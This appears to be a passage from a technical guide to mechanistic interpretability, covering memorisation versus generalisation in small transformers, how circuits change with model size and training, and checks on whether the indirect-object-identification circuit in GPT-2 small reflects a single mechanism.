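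on $n$ training examples, where $L$ is its loss per example in natural-log units. Going from a million to a billion examples multiplies the first term by 1,000 and the second only by 1.5 times, so a complex solution with a slightly lower loss eventually wins, as the memorised urns did.

This measure accounts for the architecture, which compressed program size misses, and for sharing, which both other measures miss. But it requires a trained model, so it can't be used to assess a sketch made in advance. Researchers estimate it by letting the parameters drift at random near the solution and recording how much the loss rises, and the estimate can depend on the settings used. The measure also summarises everything the network does on the chosen data in one number. A large table and an intricate procedure can have the same coefficient, so a low value suggests that the solution is simple but doesn't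 identify it.

| Measure | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed program size | Before training | What is cheap for a transformer; parts shared with other behaviours |
| Length in RASP-L or C-RASP | Before training, if someone can write the program | The size of tables; parts shared with other behaviours |
| Local learning coefficient | After training | Which algorithm the network uses |

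The measures use different units, so their rankings of the candidates are more useful than their values. If compressed size and C-RASP length both rank the simple program ahead of the long tail of special cases, the bend in the sketch is fairly reliable. If they disagree, the model may have taken the other route, and the researcher should prepare prompts on which the two routes give different answers.

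## Placing a given model on the curve: size and training

A sketch of the loss-complexity curve shows the solutions a model could have learned, but the researcher still has to judge which one a given model learned. The model may have stopped at a crude rule, reached the simple algorithm, or added so many special cases that the algorithm is hard to see. The model's size and how long it was trained both affect which solution it learns. The cleanest evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial data, because researchers can write down the competing solutions exactly.

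### Three settings with two known solutions

Wurgaft and colleagues ran three experiments, including the urn experiment described earlier. In each, they drew a fixed number $D$ of tasks at random from a wide range, trained a transformer on sequences from those $D$ tasks, and compared its predictions with two ideal strategies.

- In the urn setting, a task is one urn, and the model predicts the colour of the next ball. Each ball goes back before the next draw.
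- In linear regression, a task is a hidden list of weights $w$. The model sees inputs $x$ alternating with noisy outputs $w \cdot x + \epsilon$, and predicts the output for the latest input.
- In classification, a task is an item paired with a label, 0 or 1. The model sees a series of noisy items with their labels, then one of those items again without its label, which it has to supply.

The memorising predictor treats the $D$ training tasks as the only ones that exist. It works out how likely each of them is, given the sequence so far, and averages their predictions:

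$$M(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \sum_{w\,\in\,\text{training tasks}} p(w \mid s_{<i})\, f_w(s_i),$$

where $f_w(s_i)$ is the probability of the next item under task $w$. The generalising predictor $G$ does the same for the whole range that the tasks came from, so the sum becomes an integral. For urns with $m$ colours, the integral reduces to a simple count. If $n_c$ of the first $n$ balls had colour $c$, the next ball has that colour with probability $(n_c+1)/(n+m)$.

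Suppose there are two colours of ball and the training data came from two urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. After a single red ball, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 82% and the generalising predictor gives it 67%. The memorising predictor is better on these two urns. On a new urn that is half red, its estimate never settles on 50%, while the generalising predictor's does after enough draws.

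In this setting, the generalising predictor $G$ is the simple algorithm and the memorising predictor $M$ is the table. Wurgaft and colleagues placed each trained transformer on a scale from 0, where its outputs match $G$, to 1, where they match $M$. In all three settings, as reported earlier for urns, more tasks favoured $G$ and longer training favoured $M$.

### The log-odds formula

The simplified trade-off given earlier treats every training example as equally strong evidence. In Wurgaft and colleagues' full version, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising after $N$ training steps is

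$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

The first term is the evidence from the data. $\Delta L(D)$ is the average loss of the generalising predictor minus that of the memorising one, measured on the training tasks. This difference is positive but shrinks as $D$ grows. Evidence grows with training, but more slowly than the number of steps. The exponent $1-\alpha$ captures this slower growth and comes from the usual finding that a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of data. The constant $\gamma$ sets the scale.

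The second term penalizes complexity, and $\Delta K(D)^\beta$ is shorthand for $\log 2\,(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta)$. Here $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the compressed sizes, in bits, of the code and data that each predictor needs. The exponent $\beta$ converts program length into a complexity penalty for a transformer.

The model's prediction is then a weighted average,

$$\sigma(\eta)\,M + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

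At $\eta = 0$ the two predictors have equal weight, and at $\eta = 3$ the memorising one has 95%. The evidence overtakes the penalty, and the model switches to memorising, at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For example, if $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty while halving the loss advantage would delay the switch sixteenfold. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

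The formula has three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which the team fitted to checkpoints from 11 training runs. They then varied the width of the MLP layers, the sequence length and the dimension of the tasks, and drew 72 maps of behaviour across $N$ and $D$. The formula matched the transformers' predictions closely, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in linear regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification. It also worked for combinations of $N$ and $D$ left out of the fit. They never used the models' weights, so the match in outputs doesn't establish that a network contains two separate programs.

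The result for model size is the most useful one for choosing a behaviour. Transformers with wider MLP layers memorised more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. Even a small change in $\beta$ has a large effect. If the table takes 10,000 bits and the simple algorithm 1,000, lowering $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.8 divides the penalty by about 2.6. With $\alpha$ again at 0.5, the switch to the table would come nearly seven times sooner. The fall in $\beta$ with width agrees with the allocation argument, in which a larger capacity lowers the penalty on each unit of complexity. A larger or longer-trained model is therefore more likely to have gone past the simple algorithm, provided that a more complex solution predicts the training data better.

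### A race between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internals of networks with a similar choice of strategies. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ ten-state Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. The network could either estimate these probabilities from the sequence or memorise the $K$ tables and identify which one applied. Either approach could use counts of single states or of neighbouring pairs, giving four strategies. The networks passed through several of them during training, and Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each.

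The best estimating strategy uses an induction head that averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In the best memorising strategy, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, attention in the second layer averages these codes into one vector that identifies the chain, and the last MLP layer predicts the next state from that vector and the current state. When the team patched the vector from one chain's sequence into a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain's probabilities.

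With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised without forming an induction head. Above that number, the induction head formed first. At 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random seed. Of 64 otherwise identical runs, some formed an induction head early and others still had none after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race, in which the first circuit to predict well takes over and the other stops receiving useful gradients. When they slowed learning in the induction circuit, without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised the threshold tenfold.

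A second threshold, at an estimated 7,000 chains, seems to come from the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network estimates first and memorises later, as Wurgaft and colleagues' models did. Above 7,000 chains, it would keep estimating however long it trained. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the final MLP lowered this second threshold by a factor of ten.

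Because of the race between solutions, a model's position on the curve may depend on more than loss and complexity. A model may lack the simple algorithm because a rival solution formed sooner, and two models of the same size trained on the same data can end up with different mechanisms. When either mechanism could form first, one trained model is weak evidence of which mechanism another will have. The outputs don't identify the circuit either, since the stripped-down version had no induction head and still learned to estimate when the vector was large enough and there were many chains.

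### From artificial data to web text

Longer training doesn't always move a model away from the readable solution. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB. The model saw one complete example made of arbitrary tokens, then two new tokens, and had to supply the third. To test whether the model represented the rule abstractly, they swapped its internal signal for "this token plays role A" with the one for role B and counted how often its answer changed to the one the other rule requires.

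When models reached 95% accuracy, the swap flipped none of the answers with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and nearly all with 500 or more. The models with small vocabularies had evidently found a statistical shortcut. When Li and Webb kept training them long after their accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply, so these models learned the abstract rule late. The urn models moved the other way, from the general procedure to the table, probably because the best solution was different. The table predicts better than the general procedure for a fixed set of urns, while nothing can beat the exact rule for ABA and ABB. In both experiments, longer training favoured the solution that fitted the training data better.

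In another version of the task, each token appeared in only one role throughout training. Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell to almost zero. So we can't use a high score on prompts that resemble the training text to place a model on the curve when a shortcut would score equally well.

These experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Nobody can list the tasks in web text, so nobody can calculate $\Delta L$ or $\Delta K$ for a real behaviour, and a threshold like 94 chains has no equivalent there. Wurgaft and colleagues also point out that their settings allowed only two serious strategies, while a behaviour in a language model may have dozens of possible solutions.

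A small model can share only part of a large model's mechanism. Li and Webb's transformers inferred the rule with attention heads like those that earlier work had found in large pretrained models. They then applied the rule by gradually rotating the internal representation, whereas the large models use two further kinds of attention head.

The structure of artificial data also matters. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, trained identical models on two kinds of artificial text. In one, each token depended only on the few before it. In the other, a grammar built documents from sentences and sentences from phrases. Only the model trained on the grammar's text developed induction heads and the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network compensate when researchers disable an earlier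 part. OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural text, shows both. An experiment on artificial data is therefore more relevant to a language model if the data share the kind of structure that the behaviour depends on.

### Plotting loss across a family of models

For a natural behaviour, the practical test is to run a family of models of increasing size and plot their loss on it. Pythia is convenient because its models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all learned from the same text, and each comes with 154 checkpoints from its training. If a behaviour has two possible answers, the loss on the choice between them follows from the logit difference $\Delta$:

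$$\log_2\!\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big) \text{ bits}.$$

A logit difference of zero costs one bit, and one of 3.56 costs about 0.04 bits. Averaging this over natural examples gives a number that the researcher can set beside the losses of the hand-written rules from the previous section. For the subject–verb rules, an invented family of models might look like this, with each rule's own loss in brackets:

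| Parameters | Loss in bits | Rule with the closest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.60 | None: worse than agreeing with the latest noun |
| 160 million | 0.34 | Latest noun (0.33) |
| 410 million | 0.16 | Latest noun outside a prepositional phrase (0.15) |
| 1.4 billion | 0.09 | True subject (0.09) |
| 6.9 billion | 0.04 | None: better than every rule on the list |

The first three models have not learned the full grammatical rule, but the fourth may have. The largest has learned something more. It may handle exceptions such as "the team are", or it may just be better at recognising doubtful cases and hedging on them.

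Matching losses only suggest that the model uses a particular rule, because a mixture of other rules could produce the same average loss. The researcher should also test the model on prompts where the rules disagree, such as "The keys to the cabinet". If the model with 160 million parameters gets half of these right, it isn't simply following the latest noun.

### Sharp drops and gradual gains

Even without a list of rules, the shape of the plot can suggest whether a prediction depends on one skill or many. Michaud and colleagues, whose theory treats knowledge as discrete skills called quanta, use terms from genetics for the two extremes. A monogenic prediction depends on a single quantum, so its loss stays flat as models grow and then drops once, at the size where models first learn that quantum. A polygenic prediction depends on many quanta that models learn at different sizes, so its loss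 falls gradually. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, though on some tokens it dropped abruptly at a single size.

A single drop in loss makes a behaviour a better candidate. It suggests that one mechanism accounts for most of the improvement, and researchers can compare the last model before the drop with the first one after it. Steady gains suggest that many separate pieces of knowledge contribute, as they would in a bag of heuristics. A researcher could still study such a behaviour, but would probably do better to narrow it to inputs on which the loss drops once.

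Neither an abrupt drop nor a smooth curve is conclusive. A quantum can be a memorised fact, so the loss on predicting "Obama" after "Barack" would also drop abruptly, with no algorithm involved. If loss on invented names falls at the same model size as loss on real ones, the model has learned a procedure. A smooth average curve can hide many sharp drops at different sizes, as in the parity experiment, so it is worth plotting a few dozen prompts separately.

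One training run per size isn't enough to tell a real drop in loss from a lucky seed, so Michaud and colleagues suggest averaging over several seeds. They also acknowledge that the discreteness may not exist, and that what looks like many small quanta could be a smooth process. Conversely, several quanta that models learn at similar sizes would look like one. Accuracy is a worse measure than loss because it can jump from 0 to 100% when a small increase puts the right answer's probability above that of the most likely wrong answer.

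A mechanism made of a few clear parts can also produce gradual gains during training. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a neuron in a Pythia model that detects German text. The model learned this neuron and many common German word sequences early and independently of each other. Its predictions of those sequences then gradually came to depend on the neuron. A researcher who looked only for sharp drops in loss would have missed this circuit.

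### Planning in Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes in detail models on either side of a threshold. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a language model chooses a later word first and then fits the words before it to that choice. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, the right article is "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on prompts like this one. They also used prompts whose next verb, "is" or "are", depends on the answer to a small sum, and Spanish prompts that require "el" or "la".

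All the models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always chose "a", so they never got "an" right. Accuracy on "an" rose smoothly through the middle sizes, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%. A test set with mostly "a" answers would have made every model look capable. The smaller models chose the wrong earlier word even when they could find the later one. On the sums, for example, they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

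Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the activity of an MLP layer as a small number of active features, most of which a person can label. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and led to features that favour "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made correct "an" answers less likely. Where models had failed, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

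The middle-sized models had a working mechanism for choosing "an" in anticipation of "accountant", but often didn't use it. Far fewer planning features were active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. The smallest models seldom had any active, while the largest had many whether they were right or wrong. A model can thus contain parts of an algorithm without having all of it. Someone who studied only the 4-billion-parameter model's successes would find a clear mechanism and overestimate how much of the model's behaviour it explains.

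The models showed only the beginnings of a harder form of planning, in which a model shapes a line around a rhyme chosen in advance. The team gave them 985 opening lines and asked them to complete a rhyming couplet. Qwen-3 14B produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the internal signal for the rhyme with the signal for a different one, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the signal controls the last word. But the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line did. Earlier work had found this kind of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

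Hanna and Ameisen conclude that whether a model plans on a given task depends on its capacity and on the task's complexity, frequency and importance to the loss. The loss-complexity curve involves the same factors. One model can be past the bend for choosing "an" and well short of it for writing couplets, so planning in general is too broad a behaviour to place on a curve.

### Testing the smallest-capable-model rule

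Nanda advises starting with the smallest model that can do the task. Another reason to do this is that the first model after a sharp drop has had the least spare capacity for refinements, so its algorithm should be the easiest to see. The Qwen-3 results suggest also requiring that the model succeed consistently, including on the rarer answer. The evidence is mixed on whether the explanation also holds for larger models.

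The most encouraging evidence comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which studied IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement and a gendered-pronoun task in Pythia models. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, never learned IOI, but the others all ended up performing about equally well. The smallest model that could do IOI therefore had 160 million parameters.

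Tigges and colleagues worked out that model's IOI circuit by hand and found steps much like those in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared, also contributed by pushing down the wrong name. The team then measured how much each step mattered in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. On a scale where 100% means that a step accounts for everything that could have influenced the next one, scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The main difference from the 160-million-parameter model was that the larger models used duplicate token heads.

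Circuits tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations of 0.72 for IOI and agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. A larger circuit is harder to describe even if the algorithm is the same, which is a reason to start with a small model. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks allow a wider range of algorithms and may give different results. The smallest-capable-model rule selects for the same kind of task, so its record on IOI may make it look more reliable than it is.

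For in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, results from the smallest model were misleading. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, but stated that the evidence was strongest for small models without MLP layers and weaker for large ones. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. They disabled each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on prompts with ten worked examples.

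In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the main function vector heads stayed intact. Disabling function vector heads still did a lot of damage, and the gap grew with model size. Someone who had studied only the smallest model would have greatly overestimated how much induction heads matter in larger ones.

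Part of the disagreement with earlier work came from the choice of measure. The 2022 study measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, and induction heads still mattered for that measure. This is another reason to fix the behaviour and the metric before comparing model sizes.

Changing architecture is riskier than changing size. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Pythia models learn one of two mechanisms for the same state-tracking task. Architecture and initialisation largely determined which one a model learned, and size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models of about a billion parameters with different architectures. It suggests that if the differences it found persist in much larger models,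 researchers would have to analyse each one afresh. However, Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for multi-step reasoning in Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 look similar to those in the far larger Claude.

Two circuit diagrams can differ even when the computation is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a repeated sequence. The circuits differed between prompts with common tokens and prompts with rare ones, and even between repeated searches on the same kind of token. Yet connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Low overlap between diagrams is therefore poor evidence that a larger model uses a different algorithm. A safer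 way to compare sizes is to check whether each step of the algorithm is present and how much it matters, as Tigges and colleagues did.

### Changes of mechanism during training

A model's mechanism for a task can change during training while its score stays the same. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the steps of the IOI algorithm stayed the same. An explanation that names particular heads may therefore hold for only one checkpoint, while a description of the steps can remain accurate after further training.

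Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads started as induction heads earlier in training, and that none changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism, which then replaces it because it works better. If so, the model moves along the curve for in-context learning as it trains, and an early checkpoint would use a simpler algorithm than the finished model.

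It isn't obvious why the IOI mechanism should be stable when the urn and in-context learning mechanisms are not. In all the Pythia models that learned the task, name mover heads appeared within 2 to 8 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, which left plenty of time for something more complex to replace the algorithm. One possible reason, based on the log-odds formula, is that a table of names would have to be enormous and would predict the recipient hardly any better than the rule does, so $\Delta L$ is close to zero and the model never switches. A researcher who picks a behaviour with a small, closed set of inputs, where a table could realistically replace the rule, should repeat the main measurements at a few checkpoints before trusting an explanation of the final one.

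## Checking that the behaviour is one mechanism: the case of IOI

A researcher defines a behaviour by writing prompts, but the model may not handle all of them in the same way. If it uses one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the rest, averaging over the whole set gives a circuit that mixes the two. Four checks can catch this early: varying the templates and the words, writing prompts that break the proposed rule, looking at the spread of the results as well as the mean, and building a comparison set that removes only the feature in question. IOI is the best example of what these checks can find, because many researchers have re-examined it in the same small model.

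### The 2022 circuit

Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and a person can follow an algorithm for it. They also expected an algorithmic task to have discrete steps that separate components could carry out, and to rely more on a single circuit than a loose statistical habit would. Later work has mostly tested the expectation about a single circuit.

Three of the seven classes of heads correspond to the steps of the rule: duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads. The other four are less tidy:

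- Previous token heads and induction heads, the pair that continues repeated sequences, give the model a second way to detect that "John" has come up again.
- Negative name mover heads lower the scores of the names they attend to, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong.
- Backup name mover heads take over when somebody switches off the regular ones. Knocking out all the name movers at once cost only 5% of the logit difference.

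The S-inhibition heads carried two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position of its first mention. Both affected the answer, but position mattered more.

The hardest test the circuit failed was for completeness. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared how well each still performed the task. If the model has a second mechanism that the circuit lacks, the removal should harm the circuit more than the model. Removing heads at random or one class at a time produced only small gaps between the two. A search for the most damaging sets of heads found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The heads in these sets came from several classes, and the team couldn't say what they had in common.

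### What the average hid

The logit difference had a mean of 3.56 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, or 40% of the mean. If the values followed a bell curve, zero would be 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the model would give the wrong name the higher logit about 0.6% of the time. The observed rate was 0.7%. From these figures alone, the errors look like ordinary noise around a single mechanism.

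But a mixture can produce the same figures. The variance of the logit difference $\Delta$ over groups $g$, such as templates, splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\Delta) = \underbrace{E\big[\text{Var}(\Delta \mid g)\big]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(E[\Delta \mid g]\big)}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

Suppose half the prompts average 5 and the other half average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each half. The overall mean is 3.5 and the overall standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 + 2.25} \approx 1.6$, about 45% of the mean. Nine tenths of the variance lies between the groups, and the overall mean is typical of neither. Researchers can easily compute this split by template, name order, name and object, then look first at any factor with a large share of the variance between its groups.

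Wang and colleagues had no good explanation for the spread. They thought each template probably used a subtly different circuit and that the circuit they had found was the one most active across the mix of templates.

Some of the spread comes from the names. A later researcher took the original templates in which the giver comes first, filled them with every combination of the original names, places and objects, and ran GPT-2 small on the resulting 9 million or so sentences. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.35% of them, and did so more often with some pairs of names than others. When Lisa was the giver and Katie the recipient, the mean logit difference was only 0.02, so on average the model barely favoured the correct name. When Lisa gave to anyone else, the mean was about 1.8. The model also did badly when Lisa gave to Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay. GPT-2 medium and large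 made far fewer errors (0.04% and 0.06%), with no obvious pattern by name or template.

The one-line program treats all names alike, so it can't explain why Lisa is hard. Perhaps the model's vectors for some names are too similar for the heads to separate, or perhaps the model already prefers some names strongly enough to outweigh the circuit's signal. A researcher could test the second idea by measuring how much the model prefers each name when no name repeats.

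How closely the IOI circuit matches the model also depends on the object in the prompt. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a published circuit differs most from its model. They ran the circuit on all million pairings of 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, replacing activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset had only eight objects, so others may also produce large divergences.

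The greater-than circuit matched the model much more closely. Its divergence averaged 2.09 and never exceeded 5.31, and the circuit and the model had the same most likely answer even in the ten worst cases. The bad cases also had a simple cause. They paired a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted prompt that allows nearly all of them. By this measure, greater-than is a better-defined behaviour than IOI.

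The same study gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to bound the bad cases. The simplest version uses the fact that the largest of $n$ independent samples falls below the true $p$-th percentile with probability $p^n$. Since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$, the worst of 59 prompts is, with 95% confidence, at least as bad as the 95th percentile. The 99th percentile takes 299 prompts. Running that many takes little compute, but it wouldn't have found Lisa and Katie, because with a list of 100 names a given ordered pair appears in only about one sentence in 9,900. Where the word lists are short, it is better to run every combination.

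### Breaking the rule on purpose

If the model follows the proposed rule, it should fail where the rule fails. When both names are repeated, as described earlier, the rule has no answer, but GPT-2 small chose the wrong name only 23.4% of the time (up from 0.7%).

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the model and the published circuit on prompts of this kind. Their DoubleIO format adds "Mary was happy" to the middle of the story, and TripleIO adds a further sentence about Mary. They used 200 prompts in each format.

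| Format | Mentions of John | Mentions of Mary | Answer under the rule | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 2 | 1 | Mary | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| DoubleIO | 2 | 2 | None | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| TripleIO | 2 | 3 | None, or John if only the most repeated name goes | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model performed worse as Mary's name appeared more often, but the circuit's performance barely dropped. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's. A circuit that outperforms its model isn't a good explanation of the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the gap to how researchers test circuits.

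In the published circuit, only the second "John" has a connection into the duplicate token heads. When Mary's name is also repeated, the connections that would carry this information lie outside the circuit, so the test replaces their values with averages. The circuit never receives the information, so it suppresses John every time. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after S2, the label for the second mention of the subject. It doesn't happen in the full model, and it had no effect on standard IOI prompts, where only one name repeats.

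They then used the 2022 method to search for new circuits for the two formats. Both circuits contained the same 26 heads. The DoubleIO circuit needed ten more connections, which carry information about the second "Mary", and TripleIO needed another ten. With these added, the circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference.

It is only partly clear how the model picks a name when both repeat. Two of the four S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" even when Mary's name repeats too. The order of the names also matters. On DoubleIO prompts, the logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first in the story and 1.20 when John did. One early head attends about twice as strongly to whichever name came first, and the model may begin to favour one name there.

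Where the repeated name appears also matters. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, the extra "Mary" was part of a place name, so the couple went to Mary Park instead of Cedar Park. Across 128 matched pairs of prompts, the mean logit difference fell by only 0.23 and accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. Duplicate token heads responded to the "Mary" in "Mary Park" about as strongly as to a real second mention of the subject, but most S-inhibition heads kept attending to John. Detecting a repeat is therefore not enough to suppress a name. The rule "strike out every repeated name" describes the model's answers on standard prompts but doesn't explain how the model selects which repeated name to suppress.

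I would call that one mechanism, inaccurately described, because the same heads perform the task in every format.

 Whether the same holds for other changes of wording depends on evidence about the connections between the heads, which is harder to collect.

### What the comparison set leaves out

A circuit can explain only what differs between the prompts and the comparison set. Whatever they share stays in place during the test, so the circuit can use it without computing it.

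Wang and colleagues learned this from their own mistake. They first averaged over IOI sentences, which all repeat a name, so knocking out the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to do almost nothing. They then switched to the three-name sentences described earlier. They also averaged within each template, because a given position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and averaging across templates would have removed grammatical information unrelated to the names.

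The romantic objects show the opposite risk. In the dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso started from, each corrupted prompt had the same object and place as its clean partner. Parts of the model outside the circuit could therefore still supply information about the kiss or the necklace, which hid the fact that the circuit lacked it. Mixing the pairs exposed this gap, but it also made the test harsher than the 2022 circuit was built for, since that circuit was meant to explain only the choice between two names.

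So the comparison set is part of the definition of the behaviour. The object should stay the same if the behaviour is "choose between the two people", but vary if it is "predict what follows 'gave a kiss to'". It helps to write down which words in the template the explanation has to account for.

### One circuit per task, or several

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. Using a single run of the model, the method starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and identifies which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. The paper then groups the prompts by how much their circuits overlap.

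In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, one for prompts that name the recipient first ("Justin and Daniel … Daniel gave a snack to") and one for prompts that name the giver first ("Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to"). The 15 wordings made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead, into many smaller groups. A researcher who had checked only wording in GPT-2 small, or only name order in Pythia-160M, would have concluded that the behaviour was uniform.

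One of GPT-2's main name mover heads was active in both groups but received very different signals. When the recipient came second, four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled as the second item in a parallel pair. When the recipient came first, that signal was unavailable, and the name mover head relied on more general signs of repeated structure. The labels are suggestive at best, but the signals differ however they are labelled. This difference also fits the 2022 finding that a name's position mattered more than its identity.

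Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether the usual method would reveal that a dataset involved two mechanisms. They mixed addition with entity binding, a task in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They then ran an automatic search for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the 5% of connections that seemed most important. They measured faithfulness as the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, where 0 means no better than an empty circuit.

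| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looks excellent on both tasks, although neither task's own circuit works on the other task. All but 2% of the mixed circuit's connections were in at least one of the separate circuits, so the search had combined the two. High faithfulness therefore doesn't guarantee that a behaviour is one mechanism.

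Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. The IOI variants included stories with three people and stories with letters in place of names. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
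|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily with distance, which looks more like a gradual shift than a switch between two algorithms.

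As a remedy, they propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits. They record which connections seem to matter for each example, compress that record to 20 numbers, and sort the examples with a standard clustering method. This separated different tasks perfectly. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, although the researchers had set the number of groups in advance. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Clustering takes little effort and can suggest hypotheses, but a researcher still has to test them by checking whether the circuits transfer.

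### Components that turn up everywhere

Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that even if the same components recur across all the examples of a task, the model may not be using one mechanism. They studied IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a colour-copying task and two sets of science questions in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the examples.

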